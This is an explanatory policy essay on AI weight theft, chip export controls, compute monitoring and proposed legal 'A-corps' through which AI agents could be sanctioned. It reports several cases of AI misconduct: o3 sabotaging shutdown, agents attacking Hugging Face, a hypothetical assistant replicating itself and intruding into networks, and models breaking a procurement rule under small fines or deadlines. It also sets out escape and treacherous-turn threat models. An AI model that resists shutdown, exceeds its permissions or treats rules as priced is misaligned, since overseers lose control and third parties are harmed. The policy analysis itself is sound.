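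In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest programmers exceed, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its file, so the original developer has nothing to recall. The new model has different weights, and its owner chooses its safeguards. If the owner publishes it, everyone gets access to some of the hosted model's abilities. Developers can slow distillation by checking customers' identities and limiting their usage, but customers can still use any useful answers they receive as training material.

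Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief gets the whole model at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing employees to exploiting flaws in its software. According to the report, protecting weights against the most capable states would take years and require help from national security agencies.

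Model weights are harder to copy than encryption software such as PGP, which fitted on a floppy disk, because the files are much larger. If a developer limits the data leaving its secure servers to one megabyte a second, copying 1,000 gigabytes takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer a chance to detect the theft. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They offer little protection against an employee who carries out a disk, and compressing the weights to half a byte each halves the copying time.

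A thief also has a reason not to publish what he stole, because a secret copy is worth more to a foreign government than one everybody has. A theft may therefore create only a few copies, which makes a recall seem possible.

### Finding every copy

Suppose a stolen model exists in 20 places, and investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy. If the searches are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the others, the probability of finding them all is

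$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Investigators would therefore miss at least one copy nearly two-thirds of the time, even though they are very good at finding any particular one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 20, they would need a 99.7 per cent chance of finding each one. A popular open-weight model has far more than 20 copies. With 1,000 copies and the original chance of finding each, the probability of finding them all is less than one in a billion trillion.

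Without the assumption of independence, a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy is compatible with any chance of finding them all from zero to 95 per cent. Suppose all the thieves kept records with the same cloud company, and investigators had a 95 per cent chance of obtaining those records but could find no copies without them. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding every copy. Alternatively, the investigators might have only enough staff to search 19 of the 20 places, chosen at random. They would still have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given copy, but they would always miss one.

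The average can also hide large differences between copies. Suppose 19 of the 20 copies are with companies that obey court orders, and the last is on a military server in a hostile country. Investigators would then recover 95 per cent of the copies but have no chance of recovering the one most likely to do harm. Once the first seizure is in the news, the other holders may also move their copies or make new ones.

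The calculation also assumes that the number of copies is fixed and known. Investigators who have found 20 copies cannot be sure there isn't another. One remaining copy can be duplicated in a little over two hours on a fast home connection, so a recall that is 95 per cent complete may be undone by the next morning.

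## Control of hardware: export rules for AI chips

A state can still try to control the chips that run an AI model even if it cannot find every copy of the model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to hold back China's armed forces and AI developers. Some researchers want to use similar controls to make AI safer, both at home and abroad.

### Why chips are a choke point

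Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's chips. To print the very fine circuits, TSMC needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. A government with influence over these three companies can affect most of the world's supply.

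Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues list other advantages of controlling hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Authorities can count chips, detect large collections of them and keep them out of particular hands. Unlike a model's weights, a chip can't be passed on and kept at the same time.

Chips also need electricity, and a large number of them use too much to hide from the electricity company. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, so 100,000 of these chips need about 125 megawatts.

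### How the export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also restricted Claude Fable 5, sets the rules. It rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, as do some slower chips with high performance for their size.

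The first version of the rules, of 7 October 2022, was easier to get round because it restricted only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. It also covered computers containing such chips and some chipmaking equipment (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023)). Nvidia soon produced the H800 for China, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection-speed test and, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries, extended the licence requirement to 43 countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023)). Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400. Drinks makers had responded similarly to the British sugar levy by cutting sugar to just below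 the threshold.

American export rules can cover chips made in Taiwan because the rules apply to foreign products made with American technology. A company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it wants the chips delivered. Companies on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations it considers a security risk, need a licence for almost anything American and will usually be refused. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on it, but it suspended the extension for a year after trade talks with China (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

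The Biden administration had wanted to go much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, adopted in January 2025, which would have capped the computing power that dozens of countries, including India and Poland, could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the caps to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

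### H200s approved and delivered

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, to approved customers in China. The government would take 25 per cent of the sales. Conditions set the following January limited shipments to half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they were shipped (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

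From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These figures include AMD's equivalent chip. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 approved chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links, account for 31 per cent of the approved total.

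Very few of these chips reached mainland China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had been delivered by May and that an official described shipments in July as very few. Later in the year, several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200 and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

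The Chinese government was a bigger obstacle than the American government. It reviews each purchase separately and has told buyers to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong. About 600,000 chips were waiting there in November, according to Financial Express. They would need about 750 megawatts of power, but Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of 581 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. Licence figures are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power China gained.

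### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Those figures do not include smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) gives the best public estimate for 2024. It puts the number smuggled into China between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether enforcement is improving.

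Smugglers usually pretend the chips are for someone else. In a $160 million case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors said the defendants had named false buyers, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and declared the chips as ordinary computer parts (PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*).

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. According to the official timeline in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and its agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*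 reports that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight more months. It also relays an allegation that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. Nvidia says it had the department's permission for its shipments.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and an internal review by Nvidia found no evidence of diversion. An official statement in November confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman's account in *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (The Business Times).

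The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after press reports about the company's links to Nvidia had caused a political row. This was the department's first addition since October 2025. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid tension with China. Listing deters smugglers less if the government can trade it away in negotiations.

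Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the US blacklisting of Megaspeed will barely affect the company's access to Nvidia chips, because the listing lacks a special designation for foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the gap matters mainly for weaker chips.

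### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips does not have to smuggle them. The 2023 rules forbade exporting chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of several American cloud companies. In May 2025 the agency warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)), but it did not ban rentals outright.

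The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

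The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. These checks make renting through a shell company harder, but they depend on private firms investigating their own paying customers.

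The agency's power to punish earlier rentals is doubtful. The agency claims that they were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this claim contestable. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. The same chips could train a language model at night, so someone would have to check what they are running.

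A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need almost 11 years to do the 10²⁶ calculations that define a frontier model in several American laws. But DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The 750 H100s could repeat that training in about five months.

Congress may tighten the rules further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. The Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making machines, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to have location checks.

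### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Huang has long argued that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected market. American officials seem to have accepted part of this argument when they allowed H200 exports to China, hoping the sales would weaken China's efforts to make its own chips (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). The Chinese government has been reluctant to let the H200s in, apparently because it prefers to build up domestic suppliers, and this supports Huang's argument.

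There is also good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, he tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models, which is easier than training them.

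If the transcript is genuine, Huawei could already sell far more chips than it can make. Losing Nvidia as a competitor would therefore do little to raise Huawei's output in the short run, because Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity, which the controls on equipment also restrict. Over ten years, the extra sales and experience could matter a great deal. China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause of that effort.

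Chip scarcity may also have pushed DeepSeek to train its models efficiently. But the company published many of its methods, and American developers can apply them to far more chips. The controls have probably slowed China's best developers so far, but it is unclear how much, since Chinese open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the leading hosted ones.

### From rivalry to safety

Export controls affect who has chips, but not how carefully anyone uses them. OpenAI could buy all the chips it wanted, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. Slowing China might help indirectly if American developers used their lead to test more, but they could just as easily use it to build more powerful models. The conditions on H200 sales did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

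Safety proposals would instead apply to large users of chips everywhere, including in the United States. They vary in how much computing power they would cover.

| Amount of computing power | H100s or H200s | Electricity for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each | 8 H200s | 10 kilowatts |
| Threshold of the November 2026 rule | About 750 | About 1 megawatt |
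| H200s delivered to ByteDance by autumn 2026 | About 10,000 | About 12.5 megawatts |
| Reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order | About 100,000 | About 125 megawatts |

**Registering clusters** is the mildest proposal. An October 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A register would show officials where a dangerous model could be training and whom to call to stop it. Owners could hide a small cluster, but it would be very hard to hide one that uses as much electricity as a town.

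**Checking locations** would show whether chips have moved. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe a method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time *t* proves that the chip is within a distance

$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2},$$

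where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17.

A smuggler who delays the chip's reply can only make the chip look further away. To make it look closer, he would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a machine near the server. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Such checks would have helped in the Megaspeed case if chips had physically gone to China, but they cannot detect a Chinese customer using chips that stay in Malaysia.

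To limit training runs, regulators would need to know what the chips are doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would declare its training runs and give inspectors enough detail to repeat short segments of the training and check that the results match the saved weights.

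Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of all registered chips, checking 300 registered chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This works only for registered chips, which would need software or hardware that reliably makes the recordings.

### Where hardware limits fail

Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the amount needed for the same performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four years. The 750 chips allowed by the November rule could then train it in about two months instead of almost 11 years.

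A regulator could lower the limit each year, but would eventually have to inspect ordinary companies and universities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes much of this. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Policing research would be far harder than counting machines, and in the United States it would raise the same free-speech problems as the encryption rules did.

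Hardware limits can still be useful as AI methods become more efficient. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that companies with the most chips also benefit from more efficient methods, so they will usually reach a new ability first. Controls on large clusters can therefore give the public some warning and time to prepare before smaller developers catch up.

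Old chips are another problem, because they keep working after a government stops new sales. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s and recorded 220 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory over 54 days of training. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would lose about 9 per cent of its chips a year, and more than 60 per cent would still work after five years. A government could pay owners to register old chips or hand them in. H100s already contain a secret key, so a software update might be enough to add location checks.

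Export law does not stop an American company from using American chips at home, so limiting the company's AI training would require a separate law. Abroad, the United States can threaten to cut off Nvidia's customers, but Huawei's customers have less to lose. A worldwide limit would require both China and the United States to let outsiders verify what their data centres are doing.

Once an AI system has escaped its developer's control, a register would help most if the system needed thousands of chips, because officials could ask a few data-centre owners to switch them off. But a single copy might run on one server that draws 10 kilowatts, and no threshold now under discussion in Congress would cover such a server.

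## Sanctions on the AI system itself: the proposed algorithmic corporation

Fines, taxes, licences and chip controls act on people and firms. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law should also act on AI agents, by letting them manage property that a court can take away. The agents would manage it through a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI would run. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that under current law an AI system is itself property, so it cannot be directly liable for anything.

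### Which AI did it?

The proposal starts from a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the records list a version of the assistant that nobody admits to having started.

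Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identity* for the link between an AI's action and a responsible human. *Thick identity* means telling AI agents apart by dividing them into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI announced it. The announcement supplied the thin identity, but it did not settle whether the 700 or so programs that joined the attack were 700 agents, a single agent or something in between.

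Thin identity is enough to sue a developer or a user, but the responsible human may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. If a Walmart employee murders people, it would be perverse to punish only Walmart, since the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. AI agents also make many choices that nobody reviews, and a company that reviewed them all would lose most of the benefit of using agents.

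A punishment also has to reach the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and courts always blame Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can keep the proceeds, and a court has to treat them as one person. With AI agents, nobody knows which of these cases applies. Two copies of a model may have different instructions and compete with each other, and models from different companies may work as a team.

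There is a little evidence on how AI models treat their copies. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when it was instructed to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when they read that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The inference is weak, because small changes of wording affect models in many ways. But if it is right, threatening one copy will achieve little.

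### How an A-corp would work

The A-corp is meant to make these questions unnecessary. It would work roughly like this:

1. A human registers an A-corp and discloses that they own it. The A-corp gets a unique number and is a legal person, like any other corporation.
2. One or more AI managers receive a private key, a secret code for signing the A-corp's decisions. A public registry holds a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature.
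3. The managers give other agents digital permits with narrow limits. One agent may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
4. Whenever an agent acts for the A-corp, it presents a signed certificate. The bank or shop checks this against the registry in a fraction of a second and refuses anything outside the agent's limits.
5. If someone suffers harm, investigators trace the signature to the A-corp and its owner. The victim can sue the A-corp, and a court can seize its assets.

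An A-corp could not escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job, as ordinary companies sometimes do, because the law would not recognize a separate AI employee. The law would treat any act carrying the A-corp's certificate as the A-corp's own.

The technology is familiar, since web browsers already use certificates to check the identity of websites. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which make decisions through software. Many of these organisations rely on anonymity, whereas the registry would tie each A-corp to a known human.

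Legal personhood also extends beyond humans and companies. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives the examples of temples in India and a river in New Zealand. He distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting personhood, such as making business easier, from inherent ones, such as the moral worth of the new person. The case for A-corps is purely instrumental, so it does not depend on whether AI is conscious. A-corps have an uncomfortable precedent in the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and traded with despite not being a legal person. Chesterman does not think laws about slavery make a strong case for giving AI a similar status.

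### Why it might hold together

Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents registered as one A-corp to behave like a single entity, though registration alone does not make them do so. Under their resource constraint thesis, an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal. If the A-corp holds those resources, whoever controls it has a strong reason to protect them.

This gives the AI managers an incentive to share control carefully. Suppose an agent that has to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and another agent that has to book one to Copenhagen offers to help. The first agent might let the second look up the price of a taxi to the airport, but it would be foolish to let the second buy tickets, because no court would hear its complaint if the money went on a flight to Copenhagen. An agent should therefore give full control only to agents that share its goals.

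Managers will sometimes misjudge this. Their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects until they can no longer pay for computing power and stop running. The surviving A-corps will tend to pursue one coherent set of goals, so a penalty on an A-corp will reach the agents that control it. In effect, competition solves the problem of thick identity without anyone having to inspect the models' internals.

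Judging by ordinary firms, this is plausible, though many of them survive for decades with managers who work against each other. A more serious problem is that selection favours A-corps that keep their assets, whether or not they obey the law. Suppose honest A-corps grow by 10 per cent a year and fraudulent ones by 30 per cent, and courts close one in ten fraudulent A-corps each year. The fraudulent group would still grow by 17 per cent a year. Courts would have to close more than 15 per cent of them each year for the honest group to grow faster.

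### What the agent has to lose

The deterrence condition applies to A-corps as it does to firms. Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop through an A-corp. The agent could make $8,000 by breaking into a competitor's customer database. The competitor has a 25 per cent chance of tracing the break-in and winning $40,000 in damages.

| Assets of the A-corp | Most it can pay | Expected loss | Does the break-in pay? |
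|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | No |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The threat works only if the A-corp has more than $32,000. If it has nothing, even certain detection will not deter the agent. A human owner could accidentally remove the deterrent by paying out the shop's money as a dividend the day before.

For the sanction to deter an agent, it must also take money the agent will still need at the time of the judgment. If the agent's goal is to sell all the stock by midnight, a judgment two years later does not affect whether it succeeds. The scheme therefore suits agents that run for a long time and expect to need resources later.

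Seizing assets does have one large advantage over recalling a model, which requires finding every copy. A court could freeze a single bank account no matter how many copies were using it.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that penalties would deter AI agents, because agents do not value money or freedom by default. Training them to value these things could backfire. An agent that wanted its own money might cheat the person it works for, and one that wanted its freedom might resist being switched off. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent does not have to want money for its own sake, as long as it can recognise that it will fail at its goal without money. This answers the doubt about deterrence well, but not the worry about side effects. An agent that needs its A-corp's assets to reach its goal has a reason to keep them from courts and from its owner.

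### An experiment with threatened fines

Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can change the payoffs that AI models face, but their article reports no results from it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports results from an experiment in which 12 AI models played a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

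The researchers varied how the instructions described the regulation and what they said about enforcement. Breaking the rule was profitable under the "small fine", with an unlikely audit and a $2,400 penalty, but not under the "large fine", with a likely audit and a $7,200 penalty. They ran each combination 25 times. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the model chose a certified supplier.

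| Model | Rule as a command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Rule as neutral information, no fine mentioned | Information, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |

For these models, mentioning a small fine was often worse than mentioning none. The researchers compare this with a study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres started to fine them for it, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. When the researchers combined the command with a large fine, Gemini went back to 100 per cent. Each percentage has a 95 per cent confidence interval about 20 points wide, but several of the drops are much larger than that.

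Gemini's results are encouraging for A-corps, because its behaviour changed with the size of the threatened penalty. But they also suggest that threatening an A-corp that has too few assets could be worse than making no threat, if its agents treat the small expected loss as the price of breaking the law. Other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed the command every time, with or without the small fine.

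With the neutral wording and a small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent when it read that a similar company had been fined, so publicising penalties may be a cheap way to strengthen them. But when the user mentioned an urgent deadline under the same conditions, none of the 12 models complied more than 9 per cent of the time, which suggests that an immediate deadline could easily outweigh a possible court case two years away.

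The experiment did not test an A-corp, because the fine would have fallen on the company and the AI owned nothing it could lose. It also involved a choice between suppliers in a simulated office, which is much simpler than running a business for years.

### Rights, duties and labels

Salib and Goldstein had already made a broader case for giving AI systems some private-law rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that an AI with its own goals and no rights has little to lose by attacking humans, and that humans who know this have a reason to strike first. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict.

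Suppose a rebellion has a 10 per cent chance of winning an AI something it values at 100 points, and failure leaves it with nothing, so rebelling is worth 10 points on average. Without rights, peace is worth nothing to the AI, so it rebels. If it can earn and keep one point a month for two years, peace is worth 24 points and it has no reason to rebel. An A-corp gives AI agents a weaker version of this reward, because a human owns the assets and could take them away. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner might let successful agents spend some of the money on their own goals, much like a salary.

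**Law-following AI** would impose duties without rights. Developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal instructions, even from the people the agents work for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that laws bind persons, so telling an AI to obey the law is currently like telling a cow to obey it. A court could ask whether the same act would be illegal for a human, but this test is hard to apply when an agent copies itself or talks to hundreds of people at once. The institute would prefer legislatures to give AI agents real legal duties, which would also remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability.

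Law-following AI is part of a wider field, legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways law could help align AI. Developers could train AI systems to comply with the law, use methods of legal interpretation to help the systems apply vague instructions, and copy legal arrangements such as an adviser's duty of loyalty to a client. Democratic laws have more legitimacy than rules that a company writes for its own product. But someone has to decide which country's law applies when the developer, the server, the user and the victim are all in different places. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound on good behaviour and do not want it to replace the regulation of companies.

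An agent that reliably follows the law is better than one that obeys only when breaking the law would leave it worse off, because it also obeys when nobody could catch it. But developers have to succeed in training such an agent, whereas the A-corp is meant to work even if the agent has goals its developer did not intend. The experiment with fines suggests that the two approaches could interfere with each other, because a penalty may encourage a model to calculate whether to obey when it would otherwise have obeyed anyway.

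**Identifiers** are the most modest proposal. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests attaching a label to each running instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, so that others can look up information about it. An investigator could then find out whom to question, and a website could find out whom to ask to switch off a faulty agent. The labels would supply thin identity but not thick identity. They would still be a sensible first step, because they require no new kind of legal person and Hugging Face could have used them to find out whom to call, provided the agents had shown them.

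### A shield for developers

Chesterman fears that AI personhood would let the people behind an AI system escape responsibility. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day be "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could leave an injured pedestrian to seek damages from the car, which would own nothing. Companies already use subsidiaries to shield themselves from liability, and Chesterman thinks a similar shield for AI would make the problem worse.

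Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, partly to encourage them to register. But courts could make owners pay personally if the owners had left the A-corp with too little money or used it for fraud. Developers would remain liable for their own negligence.

These exceptions help only if courts use them, and the cases may take years. Chesterman's suggestions include strict duties of oversight and a requirement to set money aside for possible harm. Adding that requirement to the A-corp would answer much of his objection. In the online shop example, a compulsory reserve of $40,000 would cover the damages and make the break-in unprofitable. No reserve would be large enough for a catastrophe, so developers' liability and licensing would still be needed for the worst risks.

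### Obedience until the agent is strong enough

An AI might behave well for years because it is too weak to do anything else, then turn on people once it can win. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. In the rebellion example, the AI refrains from rebelling only while its chance of winning is below 24 per cent. An A-corp might raise that chance by giving the AI a legal way to accumulate money and computing power.

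Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp at least lets the state watch it do so and confiscate what it has. They add that an AI that succeeds honestly finds rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would help defend it.

The first of these replies is reasonable as long as the state is stronger than the AI. The last one depends on A-corps having different goals. If thousands of them run copies of the same few models, they may all rebel at the same time. Arbel and colleagues mention that governments could require developers to train models in more varied ways to prevent this. Nobody knows how varied the training would have to be.

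### Agents outside the scheme

A criminal would not register an A-corp for an AI agent that steals credit card numbers. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration is not enough, because some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and the victim of an accident never chose to deal with the agent. They would eventually require any agent that takes significant public actions to belong to an A-corp. Businesses would have to check its certificate, much as banks check their customers, and might share liability if they did not.

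They expect this to weaken AI systems that escape. They argue that a stolen copy of a model's weights is harmless unless it is running, and that without an A-corp it would struggle to buy the computing power it needs to run. This is probably right about a system that has to rent thousands of chips from law-abiding companies. But even if computing power is essential, as the resource constraint thesis holds, an escaped system might get it without buying it, by hacking into computers or finding a human who is happy to run it at home.

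The scheme would therefore have the least effect on uncontrolled systems, which developers' liability also fails to reach. If an agent has no registered assets, the state would again have to ask the owners of computers and networks to block it. Mandatory certificates would make that easier only where websites can recognise an agent.

### Who would hold the wealth

If A-corps are good at business, AI agents could end up controlling much of the economy. If A-corps held 1 per cent of all wealth and grew by 20 per cent a year, while everything else grew by 3 per cent, they would hold half of all wealth after about 30 years. Humans would own the A-corps on paper, but shareholders in ordinary companies already find it hard to control managers who know far more about the business than they do.

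Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the gains from AI may go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also keep them out of critical industries, or let them grow only as they build up a record of good behaviour.

All of this requires governments to stay independent of the A-corps they tax and restrict. Large companies already spend heavily on lobbying, and A-corps with half the world's wealth could spend far more. A limit on their size would be much easier to pass before the first ones became rich.
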